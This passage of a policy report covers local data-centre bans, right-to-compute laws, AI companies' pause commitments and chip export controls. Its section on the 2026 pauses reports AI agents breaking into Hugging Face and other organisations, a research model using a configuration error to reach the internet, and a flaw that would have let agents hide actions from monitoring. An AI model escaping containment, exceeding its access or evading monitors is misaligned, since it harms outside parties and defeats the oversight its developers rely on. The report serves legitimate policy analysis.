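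State governments have acted more cautiously than the towns. New York has imposed a one-year pause on developing data centres above 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature passed a pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, MultiState reports. In Kansas, Governor-elect Cindy Holscher has proposed a temporary state-wide moratorium, according to KCUR's *Kansas livestock producers and Leavenworth County seek to rein in data center* (2026). Ohio's next governor, Amy Acton, supports a conditional moratorium, tied to whether companies pay all their utility costs and use only union labour.

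### The effect on total computing power

A city's ban applies only within the city limits. Jessica Christopher, who wrote the Ottawa ordinance, suggested that a developer could put one 25-megawatt site in Ottawa, another in Osawatomie and another in Paola. That would spread the burden fairly between the towns and leave the developer with the same total computing power. The Sanders bill would count connected sites under common control as a single data centre, which no town can do for sites outside its borders.

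Even one site under the limit is large by the standards of AI law. With the same chips as in the Sanders example, a 25-megawatt site would perform 10^25 operations in a little over two weeks. These measures all set their limits in megawatts, acres, gallons or square feet rather than operations, so the computing power that fits under a fixed limit will grow as chips become more efficient.

Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and WVXU reports that those with permits will largely proceed. State law often protects a developer who holds an approval. UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts of capacity at a campus in southern Ohio. That equals the capacity of 320 sites of 25 megawatts each. None of the Ohio towns that voted controls the land the campus is on.

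Local limits can still slow the industry by making sites scarcer and approvals less certain. Amazon withdrew a project in Maryland after residents objected. But scarcity also helps companies that already have sites. Existing data centres should face less competition and perhaps earn higher rents, according to the National Law Review's analysis. Limits in a few dozen towns are unlikely to change how much is built nationally, but a statewide ban in a state as important to the industry as Ohio might, at least until developers found land elsewhere.

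The voters were mostly acting on local concerns rather than trying to limit AI. Ohioans told WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills, and others objected to noise, pollution, water use and secretive dealings by officials. In Monterey Park, the ballot argument by Yang, Lo and Sanchez (*MPK Argument in Support*) focused on cooling systems running day and night, strain on the power grid and how few local jobs there would be. The political scientist Jacob Montgomery, quoted in KMUW's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns* (2026), found environmental worries on the left and concern for property rights, local control and utility bills on the right, with a general unease about AI behind both.

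Some activists do object to the technology itself, including the danger that it could kill everyone, as HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) reports. The same article cites a poll in which 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 11 per cent supported one, but the question covered only nearby buildings. A developer could resolve most of the complaints by paying for new power lines, recycling the cooling water and building far from houses, and still run the same chips. These votes should therefore not be read as support for a cap on training compute.

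### A right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, limits how state and local governments can restrict owning or using computing equipment for lawful purposes. The government must show that a restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, offers other states a model bill with the same test.

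Montana's test reverses the usual burden of proof. A company challenging an ordinary economic regulation normally has to show that the rule has no rational connection to any legitimate purpose, and it nearly always loses. Under the Montana test, the government must prove that the rule is justified, and a judge asks whether a less restrictive one would be enough.

A state compute threshold would be hard to justify under that standard. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, but training compute is only a proxy for danger, and the state would have to prove, before any disaster had happened, that the limit was necessary. Reporting duties would be easier to defend because they restrict less.

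The Act treats the control of nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, which would allow rules that address the complaints that moved voters elsewhere, such as a limit on noise. It is less clear that the Act would allow a flat ban like Monterey Park's, although a Montana court would first have to decide whether a rule about land restricts the use of computers at all.

Because the Act is an ordinary statute, it constrains cities and agencies more than the legislature, which can repeal it. In 2025, New Hampshire legislators considered adding a right to compute to the state constitution. An amendment there needs approval from three fifths of each house and then two thirds of the voters. Once adopted, it would bind later legislatures, and its opponents would need the same majorities to remove it. Neither state can block a federal limit, since federal law overrides both state constitutions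 and state statutes.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a Senate procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions that are not really about the budget, so a plain ban on state laws could have been excluded.

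Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband funding. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021, had $42.45 billion for internet connections in places without good service. His first version would have denied that funding to states that enforced AI laws. A later version attached the condition to $500 million of new money, though opponents argued that its wording could still affect the older grants. A state could in theory have kept its laws and given up the money, so the ban would have been enforced through financial pressure on legislatures.

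Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, and a compromise that would have shortened the period to five years failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The administration then returned to the same programme, which had roughly $21 billion of its original sum unspent because the Commerce Department had told states to choose cheaper ways of connecting homes. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the department to identify state AI laws that it considered onerous, and to make states with such laws ineligible for the unspent money as far as federal law allowed. That limit matters because Congress, which controls federal spending, had just refused to impose such a condition, so a state that lost money would have a strong argument that the President could not impose it alone.

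The threatened loss of funds was also too small to decide the matter for a large state. California's entire broadband allocation was about $1.9 billion, a tiny part of its yearly budget. The state kept SB 53. Illinois enacted its AI law almost seven months after the order. A poorer state with many unconnected homes might choose differently.

The same order asked the President's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, but told them to leave most state rules on data-centre infrastructure alone. Such a law could override California's disclosure duties while leaving Monterey Park's ban in place.

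## AI companies' own promises to pause

Some AI companies have made if-then commitments. If a model shows a specified dangerous ability, the company must have a specified safeguard in place before it trains the model further or releases it. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which included a promise to pause if the safeguard was missing. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, but later that year both it and OpenAI paused some of their work, mostly after security incidents.

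### A test, a safeguard and a pause

The first version sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to break. Before releasing it, the company had to have experts try to get its help in causing a catastrophe, and the experts had to fail.

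The central commitment in Anthropic's (2023) policy was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

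Anthropic designed its tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous, and repeated them each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, meaning that if a test first triggers at an effective compute of T, the real danger should not begin until 6T. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below T and the next test comes just below 4T, which still leaves some room before 6T.

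If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic had to stop training and study the model. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put in place the security measures it required. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

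The company wrote the test, ran it and judged the result. Its board could also approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The company reserved the right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

### How the trigger loosened

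Anthropic began to replace fixed tests with judgement in October 2024. The self-copying test now triggered further evaluation instead of automatic level 3 safeguards, because the company had decided that self-copying ability did not yet require them. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it could not measure the margin reliably, and lengthened the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six. It also admitted some small lapses under the first version, including a round of tests that finished three days late.

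The policy did produce safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The protections were ready, so no pause was necessary. But eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Even if that was right, the policy binds the company only loosely if the company can change a requirement shortly before having to meet it.

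By February 2026, the trigger had become hard to apply. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company now publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether those risks are acceptable. If they justify the risks largely by arguing that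 competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

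The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly. He also reported Holden Karnofsky's defence of the change. Karnofsky had advocated it and thought the specific commitments had been a mistake from the start.

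A pause by one company may do little good if its rivals catch up within months. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. When a company promises to stop under certain conditions, people now have reason to expect it to reconsider as those conditions approach.

### When a rival's conduct changes the rule

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has adequate safeguards. Anthropic must then at least match those safeguards.

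Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. One such company is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, and that company's progress ends the first. Anthropic would also be under the most pressure to cut corners in this situation.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

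As written, OpenAI's clause is narrower. Its requirements stay in force until a rival takes a specific action, whereas Anthropic now promises to meet the industry-wide standard only if one of its two conditions holds. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has an interest in the answer. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, which is close to the outcome Anthropic cited as its reason for abandoning the pledge.

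The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds a clarification that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no written commitment applies, but it does not require a pause in those cases.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later suspended part of its training. Anthropic suspended some work after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations.

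| Company | What stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Its riskier training environments | Breaches during misconfigured tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
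| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The start of training for its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic described its summer pause, which also covered outside cybersecurity tests, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

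Managers chose these pauses. Anthropic's policy by then required delay only in the two situations involving competitors. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tied safeguards to a model's abilities rather than to incidents. OpenAI's pause on its unreleased model Astra came closest to being triggered by a written rule. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's highest level for cyber abilities. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. This was in line with the framework, which requires safeguards during development at that level, although OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had reached it.

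OpenAI's September pause is the best documented. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

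OpenAI itself judged that the repairs were good enough, and announced the resumption more than three weeks later. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified those fixes.

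Under the first if-then commitments, a test result was supposed to stop training. In practice, training usually stopped because of a break-in or an escape, which suggests a simpler trigger. A company could promise to stop whenever a model gained access to an outside computer without permission, and to resume only after an independent evaluator had confirmed the repair. Such an event is easier to recognise than when a model "automates AI research", a threshold that Anthropic revised twice within five months of the February rewrite. However, an incident trigger gives staff a reason to overlook or play down an escape, and it comes too late if the first serious incident is catastrophic.

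### Anthropic's delay in November

No incident prompted Anthropic's latest delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

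Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models.

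Amodei still opposes a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day proposing evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

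Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The company had released new versions of its leading models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its current sales. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although the blog notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

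The same post cites evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure makes it less likely that the company invented the delay, but it does not limit when training can begin.

Dropping the pledge therefore did not end voluntary restraint, though some critics had feared it would. But the pauses lasted weeks and came at times the companies chose, so they do not show what either company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while a rival kept going.

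### What could bind a company more firmly

State law already makes some promises legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The industry's policies helped shape this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

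However, SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state can enforce a promise to pause only while the company keeps it in the framework. Anthropic also handles its SB 53 duties in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a sentence in the policy does not automatically become enforceable in California.

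A contract would give someone outside the company the right to object. The 2023 policy required Anthropic's contracts with distributors to hold them to similar safety measures, but those terms bound the distributors, not Anthropic. A large customer or lender could instead demand a clause requiring Anthropic to pause in stated circumstances or pay a penalty. The two parties could still agree to waive the clause, and a lender might do so to protect its repayment. People who relied on the published pledge would have a weaker claim, because the policy had always stated that it would change.

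A charter clause requiring a pause would be harder to remove, because repealing it would ordinarily take a vote of both the board and the shareholders, and the charter could require a supermajority. After a stock-market listing, many of those shareholders would be investors who stood to lose from the pause. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. This legally allows them to accept lower profits from a pause but does not require them to pause.

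The Long-Term Benefit Trust is weaker protection than such a clause. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy but does not need its consent. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer. It could use these powers to expose a bad decision but not to stop a training run. Before these changes, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check.

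Outside evaluators cannot enforce a pause either. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and its policy lets reviewers publish their criticism as long as they protect confidential information. They can warn the public that a company resumed too early, but the company can ignore them or end a voluntary arrangement. Their approval would constrain a company more if a law or contract required it before training resumed, or if the chips would not run without it.

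| Restraint | Who could enforce it | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Nobody outside the company | The board, after any required consultation |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company, by changing its framework, or lawmakers |
| Contract | The other party | Both parties together |
| Charter clause | Shareholders, in court | The board and shareholders, by vote |
| Voluntary evaluator | Nobody, though the evaluator can publish | The company |

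A small change to state law would stop AI companies from weakening a promise to pause with immediate effect, which is the easiest way to escape it. Anthropic's policy allows a new version to take effect on the day the company publishes it, and SB 53 allows a developer to publish a change after it takes effect. A legislature could require 90 days' notice before a developer weakens a commitment, and hold the developer to the old version until then. The company could still weaken the promise, but not in the same week that a test result or a rival's release made it hard to keep.

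## US export controls on AI chips, from agency rule to statute

AI companies can rewrite their own promises at short notice, and the executive branch has changed its limits on chip exports almost as freely. Congress is now trying to write those limits into statute. As of 4 December 2026, its two main bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, were close to passing as part of the annual defence bill.

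### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts these controls from the usual public-comment procedure and from most court review. An administration can therefore tighten or loosen them within days.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce requires a licence to sell Nvidia's best AI chips to China |
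| October 2023 | It extends the rule to chips that Nvidia had slowed down to stay under the first limits |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which limits exports to most of the world |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | It drops the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | The government lets Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds |
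| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let American companies sell AI chips almost freely to 18 allies, but sell almost none to countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Most other countries would have had a quota through 2027 on the computing power they could import.

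Commerce set the basic quota at 790 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 15,800, so a country could import roughly 50,000 of them. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

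The Biden administration issued the rule a week before it left office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden companies and offend the countries subject to quotas. Like the EU duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed, the quotas had not yet started to apply.

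### A payment instead of a prohibition

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In a post quoted in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collected the payment as an import tariff. The chips, which come mainly from Taiwan, had to enter the United States for testing before going to China.

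The payment gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, 25 per cent of those sales would come to $6.6 billion. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies.

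By May the chipmakers had not delivered any of these orders, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, so the arrangement may have raised little money. But it made exports depend on a payment instead of a judgement about national security, and the payment was too small to deter buyers.

### Two classes of chip

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act ten days after Trump's announcement. The committee approved a revised version 42 to 2 in January 2026. In June Mast offered a later draft as an amendment to the defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment divides data-centre chips into two classes by total processing performance and performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

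| Class | Minimum score | Commerce's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | Require a licence, and notify Congress before granting one |
| Restricted | 21,000; or 1,600 with a density of 21 | Refuse every licence |
| Restricted, if first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | Refuse every licence |

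These duties apply to sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in those countries. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 and a density of about 19, so it is covered but falls just short of being restricted. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, and Commerce would have to refuse every licence for it.

A chip is also covered if it exchanges data quickly enough with its memory or with other chips, because a buyer can connect many slower chips to do the work of a few fast ones. The H20 stayed just under the processing limits but had very fast memory, so it would meet this test. The stricter rule for new chips would stop Nvidia from designing another product to fit just below the limit. A new chip as fast as the H200 would be restricted, even though Commerce could still license the H200.

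The draft's sales ban would be unusually automatic. On the day of enactment, every existing licence to sell covered chips to these countries would end. Commerce would then have to reject each new application within one business day, and keep doing so until 14 days after it sent Congress a national AI strategy. The strategy has no deadline, so sales would stay banned if Commerce never sent it. However, the Secretary of Commerce leads the drafting, so an administration that wanted to resume sales could send Congress a thin document within weeks.

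Sources disagree about how long the ban on restricted chips would last. Lau and colleagues call it permanent, while Eastland, reporting on 4 December, gives a minimum of 18 months. Both would be partly right under Mast's draft, which sets no end date but would let officials change the thresholds two years after Commerce submits the strategy, if a committee of several agencies agreed. Officials could then raise the thresholds until Blackwell chips fell below them. *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reports that the Senate version shortened the ban from two years to 18 months.

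### Why Congress needs the president to block a licence

Once sales resumed, Commerce would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for a covered chip. The period would be 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, which covers the summer recess. The notice would include the buyer's name and the number of chips. Commerce would also have to certify that the sale would not help a hostile military, reduce the supply for American buyers or shrink the American lead in computing power.

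Under the House draft, Commerce could not issue the licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this procedure to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The arms-sale procedure has a poor record of blocking sales, largely because of the Supreme Court's decision in the immigration case INS v. Chadha (1983).

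The original 1976 law let the two houses block an arms sale by a resolution that never went to the president. Many other statutes gave Congress a similar veto. One let either house overrule the Attorney General when he allowed a foreigner to stay in the country, and in 1975 the House used it against Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. It held that a vote that changes people's legal rights is legislation, so both houses must pass it and send it to the president to sign or veto. In 1986 Congress changed the arms-sale law to require a joint resolution, which meets that test.

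A president whose Commerce Department proposed a licence would probably veto a resolution against it, and Congress would then need two thirds of each house to override the veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution. In 1986 it passed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, but President Reagan vetoed it and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes.

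The 30-day limit makes a block even less likely. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If Congress took 20 days to pass the resolution, the president could hold it until the 30 days ended and let Commerce issue the licence. Congress could still override a veto and prohibit the export by law, but the chips might already have shipped.

Later drafts are also weaker on this point. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), Mast's original bill, included fast-track rules that helped members bring a resolution to a vote. His June draft dropped them, so congressional leaders could let the 30 days pass without a vote. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, requires the notice but has no joint-resolution clause. Congress can always ban a particular export by passing a law, so a joint-resolution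 clause without fast-track rules adds little to its power.

The notice itself would be more useful. The public learned how many chips Commerce had approved only when Mast released licensing records in November 2026, six months after the date they covered. A committee that knew a buyer's name could question officials and publicise the sale before it happened.

Congress could make its review much stronger by requiring a joint resolution to approve each licence instead of one to block it. This would be constitutional under *Chadha*, because an approval would pass both houses and go to the president like any other law. A licence would then fail if Congress did nothing. The drawback is that Congress would have to vote on every sale, including harmless ones. Roll Call reports that Representative Darrell Issa already objected to the milder procedure, warning the committee that "Congress is not a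 good regulator".

### Measuring where a chip is

A ban on selling AI chips to China achieves little if smugglers can buy them elsewhere and bring them in. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of enactment.

In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so

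distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2.

The division by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the likely limit to 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, a chip within either limit cannot be in mainland China or on Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometres away.

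A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location.

A quick reply, though, shows only where the key is. Someone who managed to copy the key out of a chip could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have had officials estimate the cost of defeating such mechanisms on a large scale. Location checks also cannot reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any hardware. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Commerce's November rule requires licences for certain shipments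 to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

### More choice for companies

Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered a looser version of the Chip Security Act in June 2026, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give Commerce a year, rather than 180 days, to issue a final rule. Signal-delay checks would be one of several options, which also include inspections at the buyer's site and regular statements from an American company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

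These options give very different levels of assurance. A delay measurement is hard to fake without the key, while an inspector has to find the right building and tell a working server from a decoy. A company that vouches for its own chips has a conflict of interest, although the draft accepts its statement only if the company keeps continuous control of the chips.

The draft does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, location-based shutoffs, or any physical change to the hardware. A chip that turned up in China would therefore keep running, and officials would have to trace it and punish the people responsible. Requiring hardware that itself limits computation would be a separate and much stronger measure.

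Commerce could also waive any of the requirements. It would have to find that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips that the rules did not cover. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand, but Congress would not vote on the waiver.

These concessions may have helped the bill win support. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The version due to go into the defence bill would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", according to Eastland, so companies would apparently keep some choice of method.

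An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can report a processor's location for government audits. That makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, though it does not show that the software would withstand a determined smuggler.

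### The White House, Nvidia and China

In January 2026 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post complaining that the AI Overwatch Act would restrict the president. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that by November the White House had added provisions against Chinese use of overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bill. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so the ban would hold him to his own policy. The licensing rules would constrain him more, because they would cancel the H200 approvals.

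Nvidia has lobbied against such limits for years. In 2025, with White House support, it led a successful effort to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips.

Huang told Congress that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its rival Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This is his main argument, and it does not depend on the scandal. If he is right, a ban slows Chinese AI developers now but leaves the United States with less control over them later. Whether he is right depends on whether China would build its own chips just as fast if it could also buy American ones. Mast's draft asks for an assessment of this, but only after the ban has begun. Congress also proposes to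 slow Huawei directly through the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The Chinese government has repeatedly denounced all three bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons.

### Inside the defence bill

The House passed its own defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House bill had no comparable chip provisions, so supporters relied on the Senate version and the negotiations between the chambers. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last of the lawmakers involved to agree to include the three bills. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little. By 4 December negotiators had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether it would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. Both chambers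 still had to pass it, and Trump still had to sign it.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A president would risk little by vetoing a separate chip bill, but vetoing a defence bill that contains chip controls would put military pay and programmes at risk. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expects that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. West is probably right, though Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.

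The same arrangement would not protect the chip limits once they were signed into law. They would be as easy to repeal as any other statute. Opponents could attach a repeal to the next defence bill, within a year, just as supporters attached the limits. Members who wanted to keep the limits would then have to decide whether to vote against military pay. The defeat of the Gain AI Act showed that the industry can win in negotiations over a defence bill.

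Mast's draft amends the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date, so the licensing rules would continue unless Congress acted. This would be an advantage over the budget caps that Congress kept raising. Repeal is unlikely in the next Congress anyway, since Democrats will control both houses and their leaders support the restrictions.

The president's veto protects a statute limiting chip exports only while the president supports the limits, and such a president would probably have kept similar limits without a statute. A president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China would sign a repeal, but would first have to get it through both houses, normally with 60 votes in the Senate. Trump, by contrast, allowed H200 sales to China without asking Congress.

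## Chips that enforce a limit themselves

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a smuggled AI chip, but the chip would keep working until somebody seized it. Researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless an authority kept renewing their permission to run, and others that would block the training of any model above a set size. These chips are still mostly designs. They would enforce a rule without an inspector or a prosecutor, but some of the limits would be easier to undo than an ordinary law.

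### A permission that runs out

Offline licensing relies on digital signatures. A regulator holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one. The simplest version, which Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out in detail, changes only the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. It works in five steps:

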